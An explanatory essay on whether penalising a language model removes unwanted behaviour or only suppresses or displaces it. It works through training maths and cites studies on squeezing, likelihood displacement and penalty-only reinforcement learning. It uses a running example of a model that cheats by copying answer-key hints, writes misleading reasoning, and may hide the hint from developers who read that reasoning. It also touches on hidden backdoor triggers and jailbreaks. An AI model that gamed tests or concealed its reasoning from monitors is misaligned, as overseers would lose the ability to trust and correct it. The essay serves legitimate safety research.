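# Subtractive and additive training: whether unwanted behaviours can be removed from a model or only displaced

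## The claim that training can only add, and what it could mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its developers shape what it does mainly by training it. When a model does something they do not want, such as flattering its users or cheating on a test, they can train it further in two broad ways. In subtractive training, they penalise the unwanted response when it appears. In additive training, they show the model what to do or what to be, for instance with example responses to imitate or documents describing a character with the traits they want. Developers can also edit the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) directly, or filter the text it learns from so that it never picks up the behaviour.

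Some researchers and commentators think that even subtractive training only adds new behaviours to a model and never removes old ones, so a behaviour that seems to have gone is only hidden and can return. Others hold nearly the reverse, that penalties teach better than positive examples. The dispute matters to any company that penalises a dangerous behaviour until it no longer appears in tests, because the behaviour may be gone or may have moved to situations the tests don't cover. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "training can only add" combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

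### How a language model works and how developers train it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. A sampling procedure picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

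p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives a certain kind of answer to a prompt in eight samples out of ten, answers of that kind have a combined probability of roughly 80 per cent. Changing the model's behaviour means changing these probabilities.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights so that it assigns high probability to the actual next token across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The text contains good and bad conduct of every sort, and the model learns to continue both. The tendencies it has at the end of pretraining are its pretraining prior, and it may revert to them wherever later training gives no guidance.

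Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same procedure on a smaller set of prompts, each paired with a response the developers want. Every step raises the probability of the given response, and the data contains no responses labelled as wrong.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It widens the gap between their probabilities, relative to the starting model. The loss depends only on this gap, so training can raise the preferred response's probability, lower the rejected one's, or do both.

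Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. The model produces several responses to one prompt, a grader scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then makes responses that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training update, so each step makes a given text less probable instead of more probable. The procedure doesn't specify what should take that text's place. Researchers use it mainly for "unlearning", the attempt to make a model forget particular material.

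Of these four methods, SFT has a purely additive signal, gradient ascent has a purely subtractive one, and DPO and GRPO mix the two. When GRPO succeeds or fails, we therefore can't tell from the result alone whether the rewards or the penalties were responsible, which makes much of the practical experience with reinforcement learning hard to use in this dispute.

### Suppression, removal and displacement in a model that cheats

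A behaviour is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, while a capability is what it could do if someone prompted or trained it to. A model that could write a convincing phishing email but declines every request for one has the capability without the behaviour. Much of the argument about whether training can subtract arises because some people mean behaviours and others mean capabilities.

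Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, and some prompts contain a hint that names an answer, such as a stray line from an answer key. On 80 of 100 such prompts, the model copies the named answer, whether or not it is right, and writes reasoning that appears to lead to it. The hint is a trigger, a feature of the input that switches a behaviour on. The developers then penalise copying until the model does it on only 2 of 100 prompts with hints.

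They have achieved suppression, meaning that the behaviour has become rarer in the situations they tested, whatever has happened inside the model. Whether they have achieved removal depends on how easily the copying comes back. They can check this with a relearning test, which requires a comparable model, with the same design and pretraining, that never copied hints. They fine-tune both models on fresh examples of copying and count how many each needs to reach the old rate of copying. If the penalised model is back at 80 after twenty examples and the other needs five hundred, something of the old behaviour survived the penalty. If both need about the same number, the developers have removed it. This standard does not require the model to be incapable of cheating, since any competent model can learn to copy an answer out of its prompt.

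Displacement happens when another unwanted output replaces the suppressed behaviour, or when the behaviour moves elsewhere. The penalised model might stop copying the hint and start refusing every question that contains one. It might behave well on quizzes but still copy the hint when it appears in a comment in a computer program. Or it might still follow the hint but stop mentioning it in its written reasoning, which would mislead developers who measure cheating by reading that reasoning. All of these are compatible with suppression, and a test that checks only the final answers on quizzes would catch only the last.

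Researchers rarely know how an ordinary model came by a behaviour or what the model would have been like without it. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and test remedies on them. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built two. One misbehaves in response to a particular cue. The other was fine-tuned on insecure code and gives harmful responses to a wide range of open-ended prompts without any cue. They
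compared SFT, GRPO, gradient ascent and their own method on how well each suppressed the fault initially, whether the suppression lasted through further training, and whether the model kept its general capability. They needed the last criterion because a model that outputs gibberish no longer shows the fault. Suppression that lasts through further training comes close to removal, but testing for removal would also require comparing how easily the behaviour returns with how easily it would arise in a model that never had it.

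### Two statements of the claim

Alex Ray put an early version of the claim in a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post probably dates from before May 2022, when Redwood Research reported on a project that Ray calls its latest. Redwood was trying to get a system to continue short stories without any character being injured. It used adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail, and the developers train it on those failures.

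Ray thought this would not work, first because a model can combine concepts. To keep a model useful, its developers must let it write about using a knife in the kitchen and about cutting food. The model can then rebuild "a person gets cut with a knife" from those permitted concepts. Even if training removed the original concept, Ray expected to be able to reassemble it, and expected the same of any other concept someone might want to ban.

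A commenter objected that the aim was a model that does not try to kill people, not one with concepts taken away, and that nobody doubted such a model could kill people if it tried. In the terms used here, Ray's argument was about capability, while Redwood's goal was about behaviour. The objection is a good one, because showing that a model could assemble a forbidden sentence from permitted parts does not show that it will tend to.

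Ray then retreated to a more modest claim, the one that has lasted. Ray suggested that it is very hard to get current language models "to not do a thing they already do", and easier to train them to do it only in certain contexts. Ray considered a model to have stopped doing something when it no longer puts probability on the text in question. The alternative, "conditional prefixing", would let the model learn the natural distribution of text, including bad conduct, and attach a statement of context, possibly in ordinary language, that governs which content is appropriate. A model trained this way could still write a stabbing, but only after a prefix that permits one. In effect, Ray proposed deliberately displacing the behaviour to a context the developers know about. Ray called this a conjecture and thought it "probably testable". Inoculation prompting is a later, related idea. As Anthropic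 described it in 2025, developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is under less pressure to internalise it.

Redwood's results do not decide the matter. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, the 2022 paper on the project, reports that the training made the system more robust to attacks like those used in training but did not eliminate failures. A later, more pessimistic account from Redwood, which BlueDot Impact republished as a narration, adds that the failure rate on randomly sampled prompts did not fall at all. Redwood declined to call this a negative result, because poor choices in the training process could explain it. The experiment also does not match Ray's conjecture, which is about the probabilities of the model that does the writing. Redwood applied the adversarial training to a classifier that recognised injuries and filtered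 what a separate model wrote.

Somewhat closer evidence comes from a paper on pretraining with human preferences, which the forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* summarises. The paper tested several ways of training a fairly small model not to show three simple bad behaviours, and found it much more effective to build the control into pretraining than to let the model learn from everything and correct it afterwards. That fits Ray's intuition that a behaviour is hard to shift once a model has it. But the result covers only small models and easily recognised faults, and late correction can be less effective without being impossible.

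The categorical version of the claim is more recent. *The Geometry of Alignment*, an essay that the podcast Ethical Bytes published in February 2026, is subtitled "Why You Can't Subtract Behavior from a Neural Network" and concludes that "you can only point the model somewhere else."

The argument for this starts with how models store concepts. A model represents each concept as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a direction in space. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and opposites occur in similar contexts, since a film can be "good" or "bad" in the same sentence. "Helpful" and "harmful" therefore end up close together. The model also fits far more features into each layer than the layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. No group of neurons holds only a harmful behaviour, so there is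 nothing for training to cut out. A penalty can only add a rule like "when you would have produced this, produce something else instead." The essay therefore advises developers to stop listing prohibitions and cultivate a character, in line with the emphasis on virtue in Aristotle's ethics.

This states the position clearly and usefully, but the argument has gaps. Two vectors can lie close together and still differ along a direction that the network uses reliably, and a model that could not tell "good" from "bad" could hardly write a film review. Superposition is a more serious obstacle, but it obstructs additive training too. If every change to one concept disturbs its neighbours, then teaching the model a virtue also disturbs them, because it alters the same shared weights. Entanglement explains why precise changes are hard, but not why removing a behaviour should be harder than adding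 one.

The essay's examples have a similar problem. In 2023, Microsoft researchers tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, but other researchers later recovered much of the knowledge. Knowing a novel's plot is a capability, so the failure to erase it leaves open whether a tendency can be removed. In another example, an Anthropic experiment, standard safety training failed to remove hidden triggers for bad behaviour from models. The essay lists supervised fine-tuning, which is additive, among the methods that failed. The experiment is therefore evidence against retraining in general, and doesn't show that training a model towards a different behaviour works better than trying to remove the unwanted one.

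Ray and the essay are both pessimistic, but they also disagree more than that suggests. A single case of successful removal would refute the essay's claim but not Ray's, which is only that one kind of training is easier than another. They also propose different remedies. Ray would keep the behaviour and restrict it, while the essay recommends crowding it out with a better character.

### Four readings of the claim

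As a statement about probability, the claim means that making one output less likely must make others more likely. This is true because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, and no experiment could show otherwise. In this sense every penalty also adds something, although the penalty does not determine what. The version worth testing is the stronger claim that the probability goes largely to other outputs the developers do not want. In the cheating model, the 78 percentage points lost by the copied answer could go to honestly worked answers, guesses or refusals. If measurements showed that honest answers gained nearly all of them, that would be evidence against the stronger claim.

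The essay's detour fits a second reading of the claim, which is that the machinery for copying hints stays stored in the weights and training adds something to block it. Other researchers express the same idea when they describe trained-in behaviour as a thin wrapper over old capabilities. If a relearning test shows that the penalised model takes as long to resume copying as a model that never copied takes to start, that is evidence against a surviving mechanism. The evidence is stronger if researchers who examine the network's internals also find no working remnant of it. This reading gives no reason to favour positive examples, because a habit of honest work taught by SFT could also lie on top of the old machinery.

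The claim can also be read as saying that examples of what not to do teach a model less well than examples of what to do. On a yes-or-no question, the two are equally informative, because penalising "yes" amounts to recommending "no". But an open-ended question has a vast number of possible responses, and penalising one leaves the model to find a good one among the rest, whereas a single worked solution shows it a good one. This intuition could still be wrong in practice, because a penalty on the model's own mistake directly targets what needs fixing, and some researchers argue that negative constraints teach better. A fair test would use the same starting model, the same prompts and the same amount of training, and vary only the kind of signal. If penalties worked at least as well as positive examples, this reading of the claim would be false.

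On the remaining reading, suppression generalises only to situations close to its training data, while a learned alternative generalises further. Ray's point about recombined concepts fits best here, as a prediction that a banned behaviour will come back by routes the training never covered. This reading would be wrong if suppression trained on quizzes also held in programming and casual conversation, or if the learned alternative generalised no further than the suppression.

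These readings are logically independent, as three imaginary versions of the cheating model show. The basic arithmetic about probabilities holds in all three, so "the claim about probability" here means the stronger version. In the first case, the penalised model refuses questions with hints on every kind of task, it relearns copying no faster than a model that never copied, and a twin trained on worked answers drifts into refusals just as often. Here only the claim about probability holds. In the second, the penalised model answers honestly everywhere and the twin does no better, but twenty examples bring the copying back, while the model that never copied needs hundreds. Here only the claim about storage holds. In the third, penalties take ten times as much training as worked answers, but the two models end up alike in every respect, honest on all tasks and slow to relearn copying. Here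 only the claim about the signal holds.

The example for generalisation is a little more contrived. Suppose a network has one mechanism for copying hints in quizzes and a separate one for copying them in code. A penalty on quizzes overwrites the first mechanism as quickly as worked answers would, and honest answers replace the copied ones. The penalty leaves the second mechanism unchanged, so the model still cheats in code. Worked answers on the same quizzes would have changed both mechanisms. The suppression therefore fails to generalise beyond the quizzes, even though no mechanism in the model is blocked.

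The last case is a reason for caution in interpreting jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. A jailbreak shows only that the suppression did not extend to that prompt, but commentators often conclude that the training merely covered the behaviour over, as *The Geometry of Alignment* does. The prompt may have released a blocked mechanism, or it may have triggered an intact one that the training never reached. Training on a wider range of prompts might be enough to fix an intact mechanism, but it would add more cover to a blocked one. Developers who wanted the behaviour gone would then have to overwrite the mechanism or prevent the model from acquiring it.

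## Where the probability goes when an output is penalised

When a penalty makes one response less likely, others become more likely. Whether those are also unwanted depends on how training changes the rest of the distribution, which can be worked out for a single training step with a short calculation.

### Ideal subtraction

The cleanest way to remove a set U of unwanted responses would be to delete them and scale up everything else by the same factor:

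p*(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(U)) for every response y outside U, and p*(y) = 0 for every response inside it.

If the unwanted responses had a combined probability of 9 per cent, each remaining response would become about 10 per cent more likely, and the odds between them would stay the same. Developers could get the same result without any training by sampling from the original model and discarding every unwanted response. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) shows that, of all the distributions that give unwanted responses no probability, the one produced this way is closest to the original as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

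This subtraction is ideal only in the sense that it preserves the proportions among the remaining behaviours. It still makes each of them more common, including refusals. Suppose the model that copies hints on 80 of 100 prompts works honestly on 15 of the others and refuses 5. Deleting the copying multiplies both remaining behaviours by five, so the model now works honestly on 75 prompts and refuses 25.

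Ordinary penalties don't specify where the removed probability should go. Zhang and colleagues examine two: gradient ascent on the unwanted tokens, and "unlikelihood" training, which maximises the logarithm of one minus their probability. Both reach their optimum when the unwanted tokens have zero probability, however the remaining probability is distributed. A model that put all its probability on one nonsensical token would score as well as a model that had changed nothing else.

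Their alternative, targeted negative training, starts with text that the original model has generated, in which a person or a classifier has marked the unwanted tokens. At each position, the original model provides probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If the token there is marked, the method sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. Otherwise, it leaves the probabilities unchanged. It then trains the new model to match these targets. The labels are subtractive, but the training signal is largely additive because it includes a target probability for every other token.

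The test used a model with 220 million parameters. Automatic detectors flagged unsupported claims in 21 per cent of its summaries and toxic language in 8.2 per cent of its replies to online comments. Among versions that cut toxicity by at least three quarters, the best targeted version scored 61 out of 100 for similarity to the original model's replies, against 37 for unlikelihood and 14 for gradient ascent. The unlikelihood version also produced stray double question marks 1,122 times, compared with 4 times for the original. Unlikelihood and gradient ascent were both combined with ordinary training on the acceptable tokens, without which the models wrote only garbled text after a few steps.

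The results on summaries were weaker. At the same level of reduction, a targeted version was no closer to the original model than unlikelihood training was, though it garbled its text less often. With a larger, billion-parameter model, the targeted methods kept more of the original behaviour only until they had removed about half of the unsupported claims. The paper also warns that similar bad words that nobody marked may become more common, as the rescaling would suggest. So training can come fairly close to ideal subtraction, but this gets harder as developers try to remove more.

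Subtraction has the advantage that developers can add bans in any order, because they know that each banned output should end up with probability zero. But they can't tell from a good example how probable it should be compared with other good responses.

### What a penalty does to the other outputs

A network gives each possible output j a score z_j, its logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

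p(j) = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

For a particular output c, this means that log p(c) = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k). The gradient of log p(c) with respect to the logit z_j is then

1[j = c] − p(j),

where 1[j = c] equals 1 for c itself and 0 for every other output. Training toward c adds a multiple of this gradient to the logits, and a penalty on c subtracts it. A penalty therefore lowers c's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p(c) and raises every other logit in proportion to that output's current probability.

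Suppose a model has four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Its developers want to get rid of C and would most like to see B. The table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1 on the logits.

| Output | Before | Ideal subtraction of C | One penalty on C | One step toward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.393 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.144 | 0.503 |
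| C | 0.090 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.093 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The penalty makes C much less likely, but it also lowers the probabilities of B and D, which were not penalised. Their logits rose by 0.20 and 0.01, but A's rose by 0.70, so after the softmax only A's probability is higher. Two more penalties on C bring A to 0.962 and B to 0.036, whereas ideal subtraction would have left B at 0.220.

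The step toward B has the opposite fault. It more than doubles B's probability, but it also raises C's slightly, because it takes so much probability from A that some goes to the unlikely outputs. After two more such steps C's probability is down to 0.055, while three penalties would have brought it to 0.0006. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes how ordinary next-token training suppresses the alternatives to the correct token without ever penalising them. Their total probability does fall, but an individual alternative can still gain, as C did in the first step.

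Both kinds of training raise the probability of some outputs and lower that of others, though neither does so quite as intended. The penalty is far more efficient if developers mainly want to make C rare, but it is counterproductive here if they want B.

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland analysed the side effect of penalties in 2024 and named it the squeezing effect. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) shows that the penalised output is guaranteed to lose probability and the most likely of the other outputs is guaranteed to gain some. Among the remaining outputs, likely ones tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or the penalised output is already rare.

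The gradient shows why. For a small step, an output j that nobody penalised gains probability only if

p(j) > Σ_k p(k)² − p(c).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.538 − 0.09, or about 0.45, and only A is above that. If the developers had penalised A instead, the right-hand side would have been negative and all the other outputs would have gained probability. Squeezing is therefore mainly a risk when developers penalise something the model already rarely does. When a model copies hints on 80 per cent of prompts, the first penalties spread probability across all the alternatives. Once copying is rare, further penalties increasingly concentrate probability on whichever alternative has become the most common.

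This also helps reconcile two descriptions of penalties in reinforcement learning. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026) warns that when a model finds too few good responses, penalties raise the logits of many irrelevant tokens. *SPS* (2026) reports that penalising low-probability tokens concentrates the distribution on already dominant tokens. Both can be true, because a token's logit can rise while its probability falls, as happens to D above. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that penalties in GRPO follow the same rule, with the most likely alternative receiving the largest logit increase. The resulting loss of variety is hard to reverse in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own samples and will seldom produce an output that has become very rare. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the loss irreversible, which is too strong mathematically, since training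 on a rare output would raise its probability again.

So far the calculation has treated each logit as separately adjustable. A real training step changes weights that many outputs share, so additive training has side effects too. Ren fine-tuned several small models on example responses and tracked the probability of other responses to the same prompts. Paraphrases of the example became more likely at first, then less likely. Responses to other training prompts became more likely throughout, although they didn't answer the question. Ren suggests that this could be one source of hallucination.

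### When the preferred response loses probability too

DPO trains on a preferred and a rejected response together, which should prevent squeezing. Suppose B is the preferred response and C the rejected one in the example above. The reward for B changes each logit j by 1[j = B] − p(j), and the penalty on C changes it by p(j) − 1[j = C]. If the reward and penalty are equally strong, the p(j) terms cancel, so B's logit rises by 1, C's falls by 1, and the others stay the same. The new probabilities are 0.544, 0.422, 0.026 and 0.008. B's probability has risen and C's has fallen, as intended.

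DPO often makes the preferred response less probable, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. This can happen because DPO rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and the gap also widens when both become less likely but the rejected one falls further. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can reach the minimum DPO loss however it distributes probability among responses that never appear in the training data.

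Displacement can be harmless, but it can also effectively reverse a model's answer. In one of Razin and colleagues' experiments, models had to say in a single token whether they agreed with a statement. When the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, and most of what it lost went to variants such as "yes". But when they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the model shifted towards "Yes".

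They then ran an experiment closer to real safety training, using two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request and used DPO to favour refusals over compliance. When both responses refused or both complied, a separate reward model chose between them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

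In this failure, DPO was mostly penalising refusals, not harmful answers. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals that the developers would have been happy with. Refusal rates fell both when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals and when they trained only on pairs of compliant answers. Neither kind of pair contrasts refusing with complying.

Their explanation is based on how a model computes its logits. The model turns the prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. A token's logit is the dot product of the two, which is large when they point in similar directions. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the prompt's embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If these two token vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most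 of what they share, including the meaning of disagreement. The difference may point towards a quite different answer.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−1.2, 1) for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is then (0.2, −1). Moving the prompt's embedding by that amount changes the logit of "Yes" by +0.2, that of "No" by −0.2 and that of "Never" by −1.24. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but less likely relative to "Yes". In a real model the tokens' own vectors also change, which favours "No", so displacement happens only when the embedding's movement has the larger effect.

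For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every position, which gives one vector H₊ for the preferred response and another, H₋, for the rejected one. They then calculate a similarity score, which they call CHES:

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

The first term is the product of the two vectors, and the second is the squared length of the preferred response's vector. The theory predicts that pairs with higher scores will cause more displacement. To test this, the authors trained models on sets of 512 pairs drawn from different parts of the score range. On one standard preference dataset, the ranking by score perfectly matched the ranking by displacement, and the pairs with the lowest scores made the preferred responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

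Developers can also use the score to filter training data. When the authors kept only the 5 per cent of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. The filter discards nearly all the data, and refusal rates fell again when the authors kept much more than 15 per cent. However, they also got good results with human-labelled pairs from a varied set of models, which suggests that developers could collect pairs with clearer contrasts from the start.

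Ren and Sutherland proposed that squeezing causes displacement, but Razin and colleagues prove that it can't be the whole explanation. In the simplified setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, where responses are single tokens and the prompt's embedding stays fixed, the preferred response never loses probability, because the reward cancels the squeezing as in the calculation above. Ren accepts this but replies that the cancellation is complete only at the first token. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the model predicts every later token from a different context, so the reward and the penalty no longer offset each other. In Ren's small simulation with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, rewards alone flattened the distributions, while rewards and penalties together made them more peaked.

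Squeezing is therefore a plausible contributor in long responses, but it can't explain the "No" and "Never" result, where each response was a single token. Similarity remains the main explanation in the literature, although *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have measured it in different ways. Kim and colleagues add some support. They found that one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response, as it should. With many pairs in the training data, many preferred responses lost probability, which they attribute partly to overlaps in meaning between responses.

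Whether penalising an output causes displacement also depends on the form of the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) studies a family of losses that differ in how they penalise departures from the starting model. Its theory predicts that standard DPO is more prone to displacement than some other members of the family, including a new one the paper proposes.

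### Penalising more selectively

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when a wrong response is mostly right. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, describe a model asked to count the odd primes below 30. It lists the primes correctly and plans the right comparison, but leaves out 29 at the end and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of this response equally, including the correct steps that also appear in successful solutions.

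Deng and colleagues measured the harm from penalties by giving small models mathematics problems, applying a single GRPO update for each problem and checking whether the correct responses became more likely. Some correct responses barely gained probability, and others lost it. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept the rewards, many of these responses gained several times as much.

But removing the penalties did not produce a better model. After full training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 39.8 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks with rewards alone and 41.1 per cent with ordinary GRPO. A selective method, which kept the penalties but spared tokens in wrong responses if their embeddings closely resembled those of tokens in correct ones, averaged 41.9 per cent. These differences are small. One of the benchmarks has only 30 questions, and a single extra correct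 answer there accounts for most of the last gain. The selective method also beat GRPO in four other comparisons, by roughly 1 to 2.4 points, so the evidence for it is better than that one result suggests.

Penalties can therefore be useful overall even when they hold back good responses, and some training succeeds with penalties alone. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds something comparable in DPO, where rewards were mainly responsible for moving the model towards its target, while penalties mainly affected its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, later in training.

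Another approach is to stop penalising a response once it has become rare, which is when squeezing is worst. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that the model already easily distinguishes from preferred ones but that still cause large changes to its weights. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) adds a gate that weakens the penalty on such responses. In one version, the gate depends on the average probability of the tokens in the rejected response. It halves the response's weight in the loss when that average is 10 per cent and cuts it to below 1 per cent as the average approaches zero.

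The experiments measured how much each method changed the log-probability of preferred, rejected and unrelated responses. On a model with 410 million parameters, standard DPO lowered preferred responses by 11.9 units and unrelated responses by 27.6. A fall of 11.9 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, though for a response of 100 tokens this is only about 11 per cent per token. With the gate, preferred responses rose by 1.2 units and unrelated ones fell by only 1.4. The gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 8.5 units with the gate and 14.5 with standard DPO, so developers who judged the training by this gap alone would have chosen standard DPO, the more destructive method.

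Cal-DPO, an earlier variant, offers another fix besides the gate by tying the preferred response to a fixed target. It raised preferred responses by 1.0 unit and lowered unrelated ones by 3.0. Both methods work by controlling more than the gap between preferred and rejected responses. They address where probability goes during training, not DPO's failure to remove planted behaviours, which is a separate problem.

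Squeezing can even help when a model has several good alternatives. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model divides most of its probability among a few dominant outputs and training penalises one of them, the probability it loses goes mainly to the other dominant outputs. If A and B each had 0.45 in the earlier example, with C and D as before, one penalty on A would lower its probability by about 0.21, and nearly all of that would go to B.

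The researchers used this by first training a model on up to 64 different correct solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems before applying GRPO. Compared with GRPO alone, this raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts by 2.9 percentage points on one benchmark and 6.6 on another. The gains fit the theory, but practice with varied solutions might have helped for other reasons.

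Penalties therefore do not always shift probability mostly to other unwanted outputs. Where it goes depends heavily on what the model would otherwise do, which developers can roughly predict. Before penalising a model for copying hints, they can look at the prompts on which it doesn't copy. If it usually works the problem out, a penalty is likely to produce more honest work, and if it usually refuses, a penalty is likely to produce more refusals. This check is less reliable when the penalised response closely resembles a good one, because the shared embeddings can then shift probability to an answer that was rare in the original samples.

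## What a model learns from examples of what not to do

A penalty moves probability towards whatever a model would otherwise do, so penalties alone should be enough to improve a model that already has good alternatives. They sometimes are enough in mathematics, which is the strongest evidence for subtractive training. Other examples of what not to do can teach a model the behaviour they are meant to prevent. The effect depends largely on whether the examples are used as penalties, as text to imitate or as instructions.

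### Penalising wrong answers and nothing else

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, studied reward for right answers and penalties for wrong ones separately. They trained two Qwen models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the training used only the right solutions and made each more likely, while the other used only the wrong solutions and made each less likely.

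For each of three sets of test problems, the table shows the percentage Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
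| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Penalties with weak rewards | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt, penalties alone did about as well as the other methods. On MATH, wrong answers fell from 36.8 to 24.3 per cent, so about a third of them became right, although the training never indicated a right answer. With 256 attempts, penalties alone matched or beat the untrained model, while rewards alone did worse than no training. Rewards had made the model favour the solutions it already found most often, and it lost others that it would occasionally have found. The gain on AIME is weak evidence because that test has only 30 problems, and the difference between 46.7 and 53.3 per cent is two of them. The last row combines penalties with rewards at a tenth of their usual strength, which gave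 the best balance overall.

The other model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Penalising wrong answers, without rewarding correct ones, raised its score on MATH to 94.0 per cent, almost the 94.5 per cent it achieves with the mode on. Rewards alone brought no improvement. The model evidently already had the ability, and the penalties were enough to bring it out.

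Their explanation follows from softmax arithmetic. Penalising an output shifts the model towards alternatives it already favoured. By the same arithmetic, a penalty has little effect on a token with a probability close to one, such as a piece of ordinary grammar in a wrong solution. And since the model learns only from its own samples, the penalties for a mistake stop once the model no longer makes it. This should limit the squeezing that occurs when training keeps penalising something rare.

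The experiment is close to a fair test of whether penalties teach less well than positive signals, because it used the same models and problems for both, although the number of solutions behind each update differed. That reading of "training can only add" now looks false as a general claim. But the positive signal here was only the model's own right answers. A worked solution from a person or a stronger model could show the model a method it would never have found, and a penalty doesn't contain that information.

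### Where penalties alone fail

Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning, and saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training with penalties alone. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Penalties alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than penalties and rewards together. Penalties alone damaged the reasoning of a second model, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without special mathematical training, scores fluctuated without lasting progress, and the output eventually became garbled characters. Rewards alone also caused problems on that model, which learned to guess answers without working them out.

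*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes the same collapse in models that learn to use a search engine, and offers a plausible explanation for the garbling. It links the collapse to long periods in which penalties outweigh rewards. When a well-written response ends in a wrong answer, the penalty also pushes the model away from the good writing, and there are too few rewards to pull it back. In *DISPO* (2026), removing a limit on penalties for already unlikely tokens drove the length of responses towards zero. In both cases, the old mistake disappears because the model stops producing usable text.

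Whether penalties help also depends on how well the model can use further attempts. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, trained a small Llama model on a game in which it must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Checking an equation is much easier than finding one. Penalising a wrong solution also lowers the probability of the token that ends the response, so the model becomes more likely to continue, for instance by writing "Wait", checking its answer and trying again. Suppose each attempt fails with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the model always recognises a correct answer. Going from one attempt to five then raises its chance of success from 20 to 67 per cent.

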